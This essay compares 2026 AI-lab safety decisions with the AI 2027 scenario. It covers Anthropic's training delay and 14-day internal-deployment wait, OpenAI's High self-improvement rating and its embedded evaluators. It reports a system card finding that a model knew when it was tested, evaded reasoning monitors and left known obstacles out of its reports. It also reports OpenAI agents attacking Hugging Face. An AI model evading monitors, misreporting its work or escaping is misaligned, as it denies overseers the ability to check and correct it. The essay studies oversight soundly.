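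Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The company wants to protect the weights better and improve alignment, and it may postpone again if it isn't satisfied. Small-scale research continues. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow.

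The threshold probably didn't cause this delay. Tech Trenches found that the filing of 26 October had already disclosed a postponement of "more than a month", two weeks before Anthropic declared the threshold met. Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. Six weeks is close to the one month that Kokotajlo's audience typically expected a company to give up, though they were thinking of a company that had already automated its research.

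### Fourteen days

Amodei announced a second measure on 30 November. Whenever Anthropic finishes training a model more capable than any before it, the company will wait 14 days before letting that model help improve its successors. Safety and security work is exempt. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. The 14-day wait resembles an if-then commitment on internal deployment, which OpenBrain never makes.

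How far waiting sets a company back depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one would make it 2.5 times as fast. During a 14-day wait, the company makes 28 days' worth of ordinary progress instead of 35. The rule sets the company back 2.8 days, the time it would need to make up the difference with the new model. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, the same wait would set the company back by about 11 days. The rule therefore causes the longest delay after a large, unexpected gain in capability, when a pause would be most useful and executives would be most tempted to drop the rule.

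Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), finds the offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety research, as Larkfield did when it decided that fixing bugs wasn't research.

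Amodei calls the wait a first small step and an experiment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His position is close to the compromise that OpenBrain's chief executive offers the Oversight Committee, in which work continues with extra safeguards. But Amodei is also asking for a law that would let officials block a model's training or internal use, which OpenBrain's chief executive does not request.

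His company's plans favor the opposite course. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company with that plan would find it hard to treat acceleration as a reason to stop.

### OpenAI's High rating

OpenAI reached its own threshold for AI research in the same month. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the model's system card, which describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model OpenAI has released externally that meets the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined High as roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. The wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached that level earlier.

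A High rating doesn't stop OpenAI from releasing a model. The company strengthened its monitoring and security, and Mowshowitz praises it for admitting the rating, but he doubts the safeguards would be enough when they mattered most. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also set a high bar for a Critical rating. Either the model had to be a superhuman research scientist, or progress had to become about five times as fast as in 2024 and stay that fast for several months.

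OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports findings that a reader of *AI 2027* would expect. The model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. A model can do all this without having hidden goals, but in the scenario these abilities make OpenBrain's checks on Agent-3 inconclusive. OpenAI published its findings, whereas OpenBrain shares its doubts only with a small group of insiders.

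OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, reports that between March and October the estimated share of research tasks that agents finished on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for those that take four to eight. OpenAI says that people are still central and that its reporting doesn't signal an intention to pursue full self-improvement. But it also aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, which makes the disclaimer hard to interpret.

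On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each new capability threshold. According to РБК-Україна, the first test would be whether people can monitor a system's behaviour well enough, and the company said it would rather forgo superintelligence than risk losing control. The proposal would apply Karnofsky's scheme to all developers at once, with the burden of proof on them. A model that is getting better at evading monitors could have trouble passing the first test.

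Outsiders will have a better chance of seeing how real companies behave than they do in *AI 2027*, where evaluators get a weaker model a week before its release. On 16 November OpenAI announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. No serious disagreement had arisen under either arrangement by the end of November, so it isn't clear what would happen if an evaluator objected to a model the company wanted to keep using.

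### How the cases compare

A few cases at two American companies can't confirm or refute a scenario. Outsiders also know only what a company, its victims or its evaluators disclose, so a developer that ignored a memo, as OpenBrain does, and had no leak would not appear in this comparison.

| Pattern in the stories | Nearest real event | Match or mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a rival justifies carrying on (OpenBrain and DeepCent) | OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite | Match, though both companies wrote the exception down in advance |
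| A company withholds its best model but uses it for research (Agent-2) | Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos, and its unreleased models | Partial match, because the public knew about Mythos and some outsiders could use it |
| Agents get out and their developer doesn't notice (HQU) | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Partial match, because OpenAI found out within days and acted |
| Leaders refuse to suspend a suspect model (Agent-4) | OpenAI's pauses in August and September, and its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Mismatch, but OpenAI had plainer evidence than a memo |
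| Nobody declares a threshold crossed (OpenBrain) | OpenAI's Critical and High ratings, and Anthropic's November determination | Mismatch |
| Extra safeguards while work continues (the race ending's compromise) | Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait, and OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra | Partial match, because Anthropic did postpone a major training run |
| Models become harder to test and monitor (Agent-3) | Findings in the GPT-6.2 Astra system card | Match in some tests, without evidence of hidden goals |
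| Outside evaluators get a week with a weaker model (Agent-3-mini) | METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, and embedded assessors at OpenAI | Mismatch, although Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence from the public report |
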